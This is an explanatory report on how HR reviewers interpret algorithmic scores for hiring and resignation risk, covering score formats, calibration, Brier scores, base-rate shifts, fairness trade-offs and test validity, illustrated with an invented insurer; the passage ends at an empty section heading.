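# How HR staff read algorithmic scores and decide when to override them

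## What do HR prediction systems tell their users?

Decision-support systems in human resources score people, rank them or make recommendations about them, while a human formally makes the decision. Employers use them mostly in recruitment, to choose which applicants to interview, but also to forecast which employees will resign, perform well or suit a promotion. In this report, a reviewer is the recruiter, HR officer or manager who reads the output and decides, and an override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Whether an override is sensible depends first on what the output means, and this differs a good deal between products that look alike on screen.

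### The forms a score can take

Tarn Insurance, an invented employer, advertises ten jobs for claims handlers and receives 400 applications, including one from Joan Pike. Tarn's software estimates the probability that each applicant would stay at least a year if hired. Its estimate for Pike is 0.62, which means that among a large number of applicants with her score, about 62 in 100 should stay that long if hired.

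The screen could show Pike's result in other ways. She scores higher than 65 per cent of the applicants, which puts her at the 65th percentile and 140th in rank. Both figures would worsen if a hundred stronger people applied, though nothing about Pike had changed. A colour band might show everyone between 0.5 and 0.7 in amber. A pass-or-fail label would show only that her score of 0.62 is above the 0.5 cutoff. A match percentage looks most like a probability but may be unrelated to one. If Pike's CV covers nine of the eleven skills in the advertisement, the software can show an 82 per cent match without estimating any probability.

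HR products report their scores in several formats. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) studied four years of records from the vendor pymetrics, whose software scores applicants between 0 and 1 on how they play a set of online games. Some of its clients used two categories, "recommend" and "do not recommend". Others preferred three, sometimes in red, yellow and green, or five tiers. Letter grades are also common. On Workday's *Concept* page for its HiredScore product, an A means that a candidate meets or exceeds the basic requirements of the job, and a D means that the candidate doesn't meet them. These grades compare a CV with a job description and don't forecast anything.

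The method behind a grade can also change while the label stays the same. According to Workday's release note *Wednesday, 5th August* (2026), a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, now determines the final grade by checking each qualification against the CV, so an A from July and an A from September come from different procedures. A score can also reflect a fixed rule. Cooper, in *Applicant Match 2.0*, a help page for the recruiting tool CareerPuck, warns that applicants outside the employer's chosen radius automatically score 0 per cent, whatever their skills. One platform may also show several scores side by side. Bullhorn, for example, has a relevancy score, a "classic" matching score and a screening score, each with its own purpose.

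A fine-grained scale encourages users to distinguish between candidates with nearly identical scores. INES told users of its SmartAssistant tool that the match score would change from a 0–100 scale to five stars, partly because the old scale had more "false precision". Nobody could explain why one candidate scored 83 and another 82. Some systems also show the evidence behind a score, but this helps only if somebody reads it. *Better Together* (2025) describes an automated interviewer from the recruitment platform micro1, which gives recruiters a four-level rating for each skill, a composite score out of 100, and a link to the video and full transcript. Recruiters typically don't open the link.

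### Past cases and the target

Developers usually start with a table of people the employer already knows about. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes a table in which each row is someone the firm hired. Some columns hold what the firm knew when the person applied, and one or more others record how that person did on the job. A program searches for combinations of the application facts that went together with the recorded outcome, called the target, and uses them to predict that outcome for new applicants.

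An employer may want to identify "good workers", but its data doesn't measure that directly, so somebody has to pick a measurable stand-in, or proxy. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a company that counts people as good employees if they are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this proxy puts them at a disadvantage even where they outperform their colleagues in other respects. The disadvantage comes from the choice of proxy, even when the program works correctly.

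Past shortlisting decisions are convenient to train a model on because every applicant has one on record. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, call this a common approach. They used 88,666 applications for consulting, finance and data jobs at a large American company to train a model to imitate its recruiters. The model did this fairly well. Given one applicant whom the recruiters had interviewed and one whom they hadn't, it scored the interviewed one higher 77 per cent of the time. Among interviewed candidates, however, its scores had almost no relation to whom the company hired, and candidates with higher scores were slightly less likely to be hired. Li and colleagues also trained a model on hiring outcomes. Where the two models disagreed, the company had hired 17 to 20 per cent of the candidates favoured by the outcome model and 5 to 8 per cent of those favoured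 by the model that imitated recruiters.

A program trained only on past shortlists can learn only what gets a person shortlisted. If recruiters liked a particular university, its applicants score higher, whether or not its graduates are good at the work. A high score therefore means that the firm's recruiters would probably have picked this person. That may save them time, but it is weak evidence about job performance and hardly a second opinion. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) argues formally that training on hiring managers' evaluations maximises the correlation between the algorithm's assessments and the managers' own, so the score gives them less new information.

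Better targets are hard to find. A hire is itself a decision by managers, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and they had performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in their training data. The pymetrics models had a different target. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the vendor trained each model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in a role from those of random people in its database. A high score means that an applicant plays the games like those employees. How good they are at their jobs depends on whom the client chose as examples.

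### Right and wrong predictions

Suppose Tarn's software recommends everyone who scores at or above a threshold of 0.5. Because Tarn is invented, we can state the outcome for all 400 applicants.

| | Would stay a year | Would leave within a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 160 | 60 (false positives) | 220 |
| Not recommended | 80 (false negatives) | 100 | 180 |
| Total | 240 | 160 | 400 |

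A false positive is a person the system recommends who would leave, and a false negative is a person it does not recommend who would have stayed. The base rate is the share of the whole group with the outcome, here the 240 of 400 applicants, or 60 per cent, who would stay. Someone who guessed that every applicant would stay would therefore be right 240 times, compared with 260 for the software.

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. At 0.7, the system might recommend only 100 people, of whom 82 would stay. False positives would drop from 60 to 18, and false negatives would rise from 80 to 158. Which threshold is better depends on how much a bad hire costs Tarn compared with losing a good applicant, which the software can't determine.

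Three further terms describe the scores themselves:

- Ranking accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores above a randomly chosen person without it. A coin toss would reach 50 per cent; the model that Li and colleagues trained on hiring outcomes reached 64.
- Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and what happens, so that of the people given 70 per cent, about 70 per cent have the outcome. A system can rank people well while all its probabilities are 20 points too high.
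- Validity is the correlation between a score and later performance on the job, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

No real employer could fill in Tarn's table, because an employer that hires ten people learns only how those ten turn out. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants on the CV alone, and 90 per cent of interviews led to no hire. Some developers fill the gap by recording every applicant who was not interviewed as someone the firm would not have hired, which assumes that the recruiters were right every time. Missing outcomes also make the reviewer's feedback lopsided, because Tarn finds out when someone it hired resigns (a false positive) but not when someone it rejected does well elsewhere (a false negative).

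Resignation forecasts pose a different problem. Suppose Tarn has 600 employees and 72 leave in a normal year, a base rate of 12 per cent. Its software puts 50 of them, including a claims handler named Colin Marsh, in a "high risk" band with an average probability of 30 per cent. The label is fair, since their average risk is two and a half times the base rate. But 35 of the 50 will probably stay, so a manager who reads "high risk" as "about to leave" will be wrong about most of them. Tarn will at least see which of its 600 employees stay and which leave. But if the manager gives Marsh a pay rise and he stays, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the rise worked.

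### Who reaches the reviewer

Systems also differ in how much they do with a score. Some only inform, as when Marsh's manager sees a probability and weighs it with everything else. Some recommend a shortlist or a grade. Others act unless someone intervenes, for instance by sending automatic rejections. An article in the trade publication Chief Talent Officer describes a similar scale and adds a lowest step, "assist", for work such as drafting a job description. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) distinguish a system's permission to act in the workflow from its authority over the employment decision, since software may contact or interview candidates while a person still decides whom to hire.

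A tool that only recommends candidates can still exclude some of them through the order in which it lists them. According to Greenhouse's *Talent Matching, bias audits and transparency* page, its matching tool cannot automatically advance or reject anyone, so it recommends. Joan Pike is 140th on Tarn's list, above the threshold, and the system has recommended her. But the recruiter starts at the top and has time for only 60 CVs, so nobody will read her application, which has the same effect as a rejection even though nobody has rejected her. Greenhouse groups candidates by match category and then orders them by application date, so the date can determine whose applications get read within a large group of strong matches.

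Chief Talent Officer gives the example of a tool that removes 450 of 600 applicants before the hiring manager looks. The manager makes the final choice from the remaining 150. The article also describes how firms drift into this without anyone approving the change as a whole. A tool first summarises CVs and then ranks them, somebody sets a cut-off because there are too many applications, and later the cut-off starts to trigger rejection emails.

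In the pymetrics data, an average of 41.8 per cent of applications per position fell below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejected, because a position drew 2,404 applications on average and no staff could read them all. Staff have more room to consider low-scoring applicants when the pool is smaller, and Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier work in which recruiters shortlisted between 18 and 31 per cent of applicants from the bottom half of a ranking. But Zhao and Wei point out that even a perfect ranking at a later stage cannot bring back a qualified candidate whom an earlier stage left out. Reviewers can override only what they see, so in a heavily filtered process they can catch false positives much more easily than false negatives.

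Reviewers may also have helped determine the score they are reading. IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren’t filtering out good IT candidates* reports that recruiting staff choose how much each requirement counts in their tools, which changes candidates' scores.

### How many employers use them

Surveys from 2026 give very different figures, largely because they asked different people different questions. SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, based *The State of AI in HR 2026* on a December 2025 survey of its research panel (the text gives 1,908 respondents, the methodology note 1,722). In that survey, 39 per cent of organisations used AI in HR and 27 per cent used it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60 per cent used AI in HR. Of all respondents, 56 per cent said that they did not formally measure whether their AI investments succeeded.

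Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in the US, UK, Germany, Australia and Ireland. According to The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026), about 5 per cent of applications reached an interview, and 41 per cent of respondents already used AI to conduct interviews. TechRadar's *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* reports from the same survey that 79 per cent of UK and Irish hirers use AI, typically to filter applications. People who hire full-time are more likely to have such tools than HR staff in general, and Greenhouse has a commercial interest in the results. In a separate Greenhouse report on the US, only 21 per cent of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people, according to IT Brew.

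The Singapore National Employers Federation surveyed 1,000 employers in June and July 2026. The Straits Times' *Nearly half of Singapore employers use AI for recruitment and hiring* reports that 49 per cent used AI in recruitment, 45 per cent in managing performance, 26 per cent in setting pay and 15 per cent in handling exits. Some also used it to analyse the risk of resignation. In CNA's *Most firms now use AI in HR processes*, the federation reports that a person confirms the final decision in 85 per cent of nearly 3,000 uses. The 85 per cent is a share of uses, not of the people affected. Of the uses without human sign-off, 73 per cent were routine or high-volume work such as CV screening, where one use may cover thousands of applicants.

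Adoption looks lower in Europe. A working group of the EAPM, a European association of HR bodies, surveyed 327 HR professionals in 30 countries, most of them heads of HR. CIPD, the British professional body, reports that 19 per cent described AI as integrated into their workflows and 43 per cent used it informally. Sixty per cent used no AI for work such as spotting high-potential staff and planning succession.

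### Two ways to fail

A reviewer can accept a wrong recommendation or overrule a right one. Tarn's recruiter would make the first mistake if she interviewed one of the 60 false positives because the screen shows "recommended", and overlooked the four jobs in two years listed on the CV. Psychologists call the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, even when there is clear evidence against it, automation bias. The recruiter would make the second mistake if she dropped one of the 160 good recommendations because the applicant seemed flat on the phone. Many such mistakes come from algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice that is more accurate than the alternative, especially after people have seen the system err.

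Correcting one failure can easily worsen the other, since a recruiter who learns to distrust the screen will catch more bad recommendations but also reject more good ones. A single outcome does not show which failure occurred. If Pike joins Tarn and leaves after five months, that does not make a forecast of 0.62 wrong, because the forecast allowed for 38 such departures in every hundred. CNA reports that 36 per cent of employers in the Singapore survey said they were concerned about when to trust AI over professional judgement.

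## What does a score of 80 per cent mean?

HR staff can tell whether a forecast was right from a few hundred outcomes, but not from one employee's departure. This works only if the number on the screen is a probability. HR software also displays percentiles, test marks and measures of similarity, and any of these can appear as "80".

### Probability, percentile or similarity

Some products do forecast an outcome. According to Oracle's *How Voluntary Termination Is Predicted*, the percentage its HR software gives each employee is the predicted probability that the person will resign. An employer can test these predictions by checking whether about 80 in every 100 people with a prediction of 80 per cent resign.

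A sample report from the test publisher SHL (2021) uses two other scales on one page. The overall result is a percentile within a comparison group. The subsection results are marks, so a 60 means the candidate answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly. Neither figure is the chance that the candidate will do the job well. The percentile, like Joan Pike's, depends on who else is in the group.

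A match score measures how closely a worker's profile resembles a job's requirements. In Oracle's example, a job requires artificial intelligence and data science, and a worker's profile lists artificial intelligence and analytical thinking. The software gives 1 for the exact match and 0.3 for the partial match between analytical thinking and data science, then averages them to 0.65. The scale runs from −1 (opposite to what the job requires) through 0 (unrelated) to 1, so 0.65 is not a percentage. In the search engine behind Textkernel's *Match Scoring*, each criterion contributes a fixed part of the score, and the customer can change the weights. Eightfold scores candidates from 0 to 5 in half-point steps and calls the result a "predicted degree of match".

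These measures also leave out things a recruiter might assume they cover. According to Workday's 2023 guide to its skills match, the calculation does not account for how recently candidates acquired a skill, how long they used it or their total years of experience. A candidate can also get a "Low" because the application is not in English.

Attrition labels can be relative too. In Workday's Peakon product, "Severe" means that a segment of the workforce, such as the marketing department, is in the top 10 per cent of the organisation for risk. A segment can therefore be "Severe" even in a company that almost nobody leaves. The label also describes the segment's average, so HR staff can infer little from it about any one person in marketing.

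| What "80" may be | What it means | Question for the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | About 80 in 100 people with this score have the outcome | Which outcome, within what period, and how many past people with scores near 80 had it? |
| Percentile | This person scored above 80 per cent of a group | Who is in the group, and what share of people at this level had the outcome? |
| Test mark | This person answered 80 per cent of the questions correctly | How did people with this mark later perform in the job? |
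| Similarity | The CV or profile resembles the job description | Which attributes count, with what weights, and has anyone compared the score with later performance? |

A number that a language model has written out may be none of these.

### Checking calibration

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, describe the calibration check as comparing the probabilities in past forecasts with how often the event happened. The scores must predate the outcomes, and the developer must have trained the model on other people, since a model usually fits its training cases better than new ones.

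Suppose Tarn Insurance also buys software for its call centre and runs it for a few years without showing anyone the scores. The company now knows which of 800 new staff stayed a year. An analyst groups staff with similar scores, then compares each group's average score with the share who stayed.

| Average score | People | Stayed a year | Observed share | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
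| 0.2 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 10 points too low |
| 0.4 | 200 | 80 | 40% | None |
| 0.6 | 300 | 150 | 50% | 10 points too high |
| 0.8 | 200 | 120 | 60% | 20 points too high |

Of the 200 people with a score of 0.8, only 120 stayed, so the score overstates the chance that someone will stay. Staff at Tarn should read 0.8 as a 60 per cent chance.

A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis, the observed share on the vertical axis, and a diagonal line where the two are equal. Each group is one point. A point below the diagonal means the outcome happened less often than the software predicted, and a point above it means the outcome happened more often. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) found points above the diagonal in two sets of forecasts. Tarn's four points lie on a line that is flatter than the diagonal and crosses it at 0.4,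 which means the software puts people in a sensible order but exaggerates the differences between them.

Chance also affects where the points fall. If 0.8 were the right figure for all 200 people, about 160 would stay, and the count would rarely fall below 149 or rise above 171. A count of 120 is far outside that range. With only ten people, six or fewer would stay about one time in eight if 0.8 were correct, so a small employer can learn very little from its own hires and has to ask the vendor for results from a larger group. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend drawing a band around the diagonal to show how far the points would stray by chance if the forecast were perfectly calibrated.

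The choice of groups can greatly change the plot. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, with nine, ten and eleven groups, and got three very different pictures. They propose an algorithm that chooses the groups by merging neighbours wherever a higher score goes with a lower observed frequency. In another set of forecasts for the city, from the European weather centre, it merged everything between about 40 and 81 per cent into a single group, in which it rained 48 per cent of the time. A vendor could pick whichever grouping looks best, so a buyer should ask for the number of people behind each point.

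Published calibration checks of hiring models are less common than claims about accuracy, but *Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) includes one. It uses records from a hiring platform whose clients are large employers in Mexico. New staff at three of these employers answered 42 questions about traits such as diligence and emotional control, and the employers recorded who was still there after 90 days. The employers had not yet begun screening with the platform's scores, so the data include people whom the scores would have screened out, but not people whom the employers rejected by their usual methods. Alidaee and colleagues had no access to the models the platform sells, so they built their own from these data. They then split each employer's cases into ten groups by predicted probability of staying. The average gap between predicted and observed retention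 was 8.4, 8.8 and 6.3 percentage points at the three employers.

A developer can reduce such gaps by rescaling, which means fitting a curve that converts raw scores into the frequencies seen in past cases. Tarn's curve would turn 0.8 into 0.6 and 0.2 into 0.3. In the Mexican data, rescaling reduced the average gaps to 5.4, 5.9 and 3.8 points on cases not used to fit the curve. Even after rescaling, a reviewer at one of these firms should treat a score of 80 per cent as approximate.

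### The Brier score

Vendors often summarise the quality of their probabilities in a single number. The usual one is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of people, pᵢ is the stated probability for person i, and yᵢ is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not. Lower values are better.

| Stated probability of staying | What happened | Squared error |
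|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Stayed | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 0.8 | Left | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| 0.6 | Stayed | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| 0.3 | Left | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |

The average of the four is 0.225. Most of it comes from the one confident mistake, because squaring punishes large errors heavily.

Giving everybody a score of 50 per cent always produces a figure of 0.25, which is a useful baseline. Tarn's call-centre software gets 0.255 on its 800 people, so its probabilities are slightly worse than that baseline. If Tarn replaces each score with the share of people in that score group who actually stayed, the figure drops to 0.240. Dimitriadis and colleagues split the figure along these lines, into a penalty for miscalibration, a credit for separating people who have the outcome from people who don't, and a remainder for how hard the outcome is to predict. For Tarn the sum is 0.015 − 0.009 + 0.249.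 The software has some information about who will stay, but its exaggerated scores raise the figure by more than that information lowers it.

The remainder is usually the largest part, which makes the Brier score easy to misread. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2025) shows that giving everyone the base rate produces a score of 0.09 when 10 per cent of people have the outcome. A vendor of resignation forecasts could therefore advertise 0.09, which sounds much better than Tarn's 0.255, for a product that gives every employee the same forecast. Hoessly advises comparing Brier scores only within the same population. In one of the article's simulations, forecasts that were 10 percentage points too high scored 0.064, which is better than the 0.168 that the true probabilities scored in a different simulated population. A low Brier score therefore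 does not show that a system is calibrated, and a buyer still needs the table or the diagram.

### Calibrated and useless

Tarn could also give all 800 call-centre staff the same score, 0.475, the share who stayed. These scores would be perfectly calibrated, since 47.5 per cent of the people given 0.475 stayed. But they would not help anyone choose between staff, and their ranking accuracy would be 50 per cent, the same as a coin toss. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, call such an assignment "not particularly informative".

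A model can also rank people well when its percentages are inaccurate. Before rescaling, the scores from Alidaee and colleagues' models were off by 6 to 9 points on average, but the models ranked a person who stayed above one who left 86 to 91 per cent of the time.

Which property matters depends on the decision. A recruiter who can interview the top 60 applicants needs a good ranking and can ignore the probabilities. A manager deciding whether a retention bonus is worth its cost needs to know whether the risk of the employee leaving is 10 or 40 per cent. According to *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026), researchers commonly report ranking accuracy together with the Brier score, because ranking accuracy measures little besides ranking. An employer can ask a vendor for both measures and the calibration table.

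### A resignation forecast with 80 per cent in it

"Our system catches 80 per cent of leavers" uses the figure in yet another sense. It means that the system had flagged 80 per cent of the employees who left. A manager looking at a flagged employee wants to know what percentage of flagged employees leave.

Suppose an employer has 1,000 staff, of whom 100 (10 per cent) leave in a year. The system flags 80 of the leavers (80 per cent) and wrongly flags 135 of the 900 people who stay (15 per cent).

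| | Leave | Stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 135 | 215 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 765 | 785 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 215 people the system flags, 80 leave (37 per cent). As in Tarn's "high risk" band, most of the flagged people stay, because stayers outnumber leavers nine to one and even a small share of stayers is a large number of people. The flag is still informative, since only 2.5 per cent of unflagged people leave. A 37 per cent chance of leaving is enough to justify a conversation about workload, which takes little effort, but not enough to justify giving someone's project to a colleague because they are "about to leave".

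The result depends on the base rate as much as on the software. If 30 per cent of staff left each year, the same system would flag 240 leavers and 105 stayers, and 70 per cent of flagged employees would leave.

Overall accuracy does not show how many of the people a system flags will leave. An SHRM article on flight-risk tools reports scepticism about vendors who claim to predict departures with 90 per cent accuracy or better. At this employer, a program that predicted that nobody would ever leave would be correct for 900 of 1,000 people. The system in the table is correct for 845, so it is less accurate than that program, even though it finds some leavers and the program finds none. It is more useful to ask the vendor how many of the people it flagged at a similar employer left, and what share of all staff there left.

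### Moving a score to another employer

A calibrated score can stop being calibrated when it is used at an employer with a different base rate. Suppose a vendor develops a model at a firm where half of new hires stay a year, and a score of 0.8 there means an 80 per cent chance of staying that long. If a firm where only 20 per cent stay buys the model, a score of 0.8 may no longer mean 80 per cent.

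Suppose the original firm hires 1,000 people and 500 of them stay. If 100 people have a score of 0.8, then 80 of them stay and 20 leave, so 16 per cent of all stayers and 4 per cent of all leavers get this score. At the new firm, 200 of 1,000 hires stay and 800 leave. If the same percentages apply, 32 stayers and 32 leavers will have a score of 0.8, so a person with that score has only a 50 per cent chance of staying at the new firm.

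Odds give the answer faster. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.

1. A score of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4.
2. The base-rate odds were 0.5/0.5 = 1 at the original firm and are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 at the new one, so they have shrunk to a quarter.
3. Multiplying the score's odds by a quarter gives 4 × 0.25 = 1, which is a probability of 0.5.

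*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible rule for the original population needs this correction. The same problem can happen within one firm, for example when a recession halves the resignation rate and the software keeps using the old rate.

If the original score was wrong, the corrected score will be wrong too. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that the corrected odds will be off by the same proportion as the original odds. If 0.8 really meant 0.6 at the original firm, as in Tarn's call centre, the corrected figure should be 0.27, not 0.5.

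The calculation also assumes that stayers at the new firm resemble stayers at the old one in every characteristic the model uses, and that leavers resemble leavers. Only the shares of stayers and leavers may change. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls such a change prior probability shift and distinguishes it from cases where the link between characteristics and outcome changes. An employer might reasonably make this assumption for two branches of one shop that differ mainly in how many other jobs are nearby, but it is doubtful when people leave the two firms for different reasons.

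The assumption failed badly at the three Mexican employers, a consumer goods firm, a coffeehouse chain and a clothing retailer, where 35.8, 66.1 and 41.2 per cent of new staff, respectively, stayed 90 days. If it had held, adjusting each model for its employer's general level of retention would have made the three models roughly agree about any given applicant. Alidaee and colleagues compared the prediction from the model for the firm to which a person had applied with the highest prediction from any of the three models. The average gap was 21.8 percentage points before the adjustment and 15.1 after it.

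Some of that disagreement is noise, because models trained on different halves of one employer's data agreed only moderately (their rankings correlated at 0.38 to 0.45). But the rankings from different employers' models were almost unrelated, with a slightly negative correlation. Each model ranked its own employer's staff well, but its ranking accuracy on another employer's staff was between 47 and 51 per cent. People who gave similar answers about emotional control had different chances of staying at the coffee chain than at the clothing retailer. Multiplying everybody's odds by the same number cannot fix this, because it leaves their order unchanged.

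The results from three employers and one questionnaire show that an accuracy figure from another customer, even one hiring for similar work, is no substitute for checking the model on one's own staff, though they don't show that hiring models never transfer between employers.

### Two groups with different base rates

A score can be calibrated for a whole workforce but not for each group within it. If 0.8 meant 80 per cent for men and 60 per cent for women, a reviewer who knew this would have an incentive to treat a man and a woman with the same score differently. This is a common argument for checking calibration group by group. But if the groups have different base rates, a score that passes this check will still have different error rates for each group.

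To see why, take a score with only two values, 0.8 and 0.2, that is calibrated in each of two groups. The system recommends everyone who scores 0.8.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay a year | 500 of 1,000 | 320 of 1,000 |
| Score 0.8 (recommended) | 500, of whom 400 would stay | 200, of whom 160 would stay |
| Score 0.2 (not recommended) | 500, of whom 100 would stay | 800, of whom 160 would stay |
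| Stayers the system passes over (false negative rate) | 100 of 500, or 20% | 160 of 320, or 50% |
| Leavers the system recommends (false positive rate) | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 680, or 6% |

A score of 0.8 means the same in both groups, but a person who would have stayed is two and a half times as likely to miss out in group B as in group A. A group's calibrated scores must average out to its base rate. Group B has a lower base rate, so it must have more low scores, and some of those go to people who would have stayed.

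Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the base rate, and PPV is the share of recommended people who have the outcome. In the example, PPV is 0.8 in both groups, so the middle term is 0.25 in both. The first term is 1 in group A and 0.47 in group B. If the false negative rates were equal, the false positive rate in group B would have to be less than half that in group A. PPV, FPR and FNR could all be equal across the groups only if the base rates were equal or the system made no errors.

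Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. The recorded reoffending rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, so a rating that was equally reliable for both groups was bound to have unequal error rates.

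Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for the scores themselves, without any cutoff. They require that scores be calibrated within each group, that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and that people who don't have it also get the same average score in both groups. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can approximately hold only if one of those is approximately true. In the example, the average score of people who would stay is 0.68 in group A and 0.50 in group B.

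Calibrated scores can give both groups equal error rates at one particular cutoff. Suppose better data let the vendor reach error rates of 20 per cent in group B too. The system would then recommend 256 of group B's 320 stayers and 136 of its 680 leavers, so 65 per cent of the people it recommends in group B would stay, compared with 80 per cent in group A. If the vendor gives the recommended people in group B a score of 0.65 and the rest of the group about 0.11, the scores are calibrated and a cutoff of 0.5 gives both groups the same error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, work out when this is possible and show that it requires sufficiently informative data. Changing the cutoff can undo the equality. If a recruiter raised it to 0.7, the system would recommend nobody in group B.

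### Reading a fairness claim

A vendor who calls a system fair may mean several things. Chouldechova notes that "free from predictive bias" is the testing profession's term for calibration across groups. "Equal error rates" refers to the last two rows of the table above. Claims about "adverse impact" usually concern selection rates. Under the American four-fifths rule, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) summarises it, a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. The example system selects 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, so group B's rate is 40 per cent of group A's. The system therefore passes on calibration but fails on error rates and selection rates.

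*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that any two of these three criteria conflict. A model can therefore do well on one measure and poorly on another, and its vendor can choose to publish the good result. Eightfold, for instance, states that an outside auditor completed a bias audit of its matching model in March 2026. Someone reading such a statement should find out what the auditor compared, and ask for the selection rates, both error rates and the calibration table for each group.

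A calibrated score produces unequal error rates when base rates differ between groups, so unequal error rates don't by themselves show that a developer did something wrong, though they still harm people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the right criterion depends on how the score is used. Equal false negative rates may matter most for a test that triggers a second look, while a professional who reads the score and sets a threshold needs calibration. Hiring often involves both, since a recruiter reads the score and a good applicant with a low one may never get a second look.

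A more accurate score eases the conflict. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows that when a score is calibrated overall, its miscalibration within groups and its imbalance between groups add up to the Brier score (a measure of prediction error) multiplied by a measure of how differently the groups are spread across the two outcomes. Halving the Brier score therefore halves the total. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged only moves unfairness from one form to another, and one that reduces accuracy increases the total. However, the two terms can have opposite signs and cancel out, so the total may be small even when both problems are large.

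All of these measures take the recorded outcome as the truth. If managers in Tarn's call centre make life harder for group B and its members leave sooner as a result, a calibrated score will predict that they leave, but a calibration table won't show why. Evening out the records doesn't necessarily help either. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes work by Sariola and colleagues (2026), who resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but a disparity of about 10 per cent remained when the researchers measured it with data from an audit study. Such studies typically send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent group.

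## How much can a score say about one person?

Test vendors often report validity, the correlation between scores and later job performance, instead of a probability like Joan Pike's 0.62. A good selection test might have a validity of about 0.3, which is enough to improve a company's hiring but leaves a wide range of possible outcomes for any one applicant.

### One applicant and a validity of 0.3

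Suppose Tarn Insurance gives applicants a test with a validity of 0.3, and both scores and later performance follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The standard deviation measures how widely people spread around the average, and about two-thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of it. Pike, an applicant, scores one standard deviation above average, which is higher than 84 per cent of applicants.

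1. The best prediction of her performance is the validity times her score, 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 standard deviations above average.
2. The performance of people with her score varies around that prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²) = 0.954.
3. About 95 per cent of them therefore fall within 0.3 ± 1.96 × 0.954, which is a range of −1.6 to +2.2.
4. About 62 per cent of them perform above average, so that is Pike's chance of doing so.

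The range runs from roughly the worst 6 per cent of performers to the best 2 per cent. Without the test, it would be −2.0 to +2.0, so Pike's score narrows it by less than 5 per cent. The score mainly moves the middle of the range up a little.

Comparisons between two applicants are just as uncertain. If another applicant has an exactly average score, Pike should outperform him by 0.3 on average, but the gap between two such people has a standard deviation of 0.954 × √2 = 1.35. A recruiter who knows nothing else about them should choose Pike, but she will do better than him only about 59 per cent of the time.

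### Why a weak score still pays

Suppose Tarn hires 100 people from 1,000 applicants, half of whom would perform above the applicants' average. Hiring at random would give it about 50 above-average performers. Hiring the 100 highest scorers on the same test would give it about 71, if they all accepted.

| Validity | Chance that the higher scorer of two random applicants performs better | Above-average performers among the top 100 of 1,000 |
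|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 57 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 64 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 71 |
| 0.4 | 63% | 77 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 84 |

The psychologists Taylor and Russell published tables of such results in 1939. The benefit of a test depends on its validity, how selective the employer can be, and how many applicants would do well anyway. If Tarn had to hire 900 of the 1,000, the test would raise the share of above-average performers only from 50 to 52 per cent. If 90 per cent of applicants could do the job well, hiring the top 100 would raise the share of good hires from 90 to 97 per cent.

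*Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* calls it misleading to square a correlation to get the share of variation it "explains". Squaring 0.3 gives 9 per cent, which makes the test look hardly worth buying. The paper argues that even a correlation of 0.05, which is very small for explaining a single event, can matter fairly soon as its effects add up. A reviewer who judges the test by a handful of hires will mostly notice its mistakes, because the benefit shows up only across many hires.

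### How valid the common methods are

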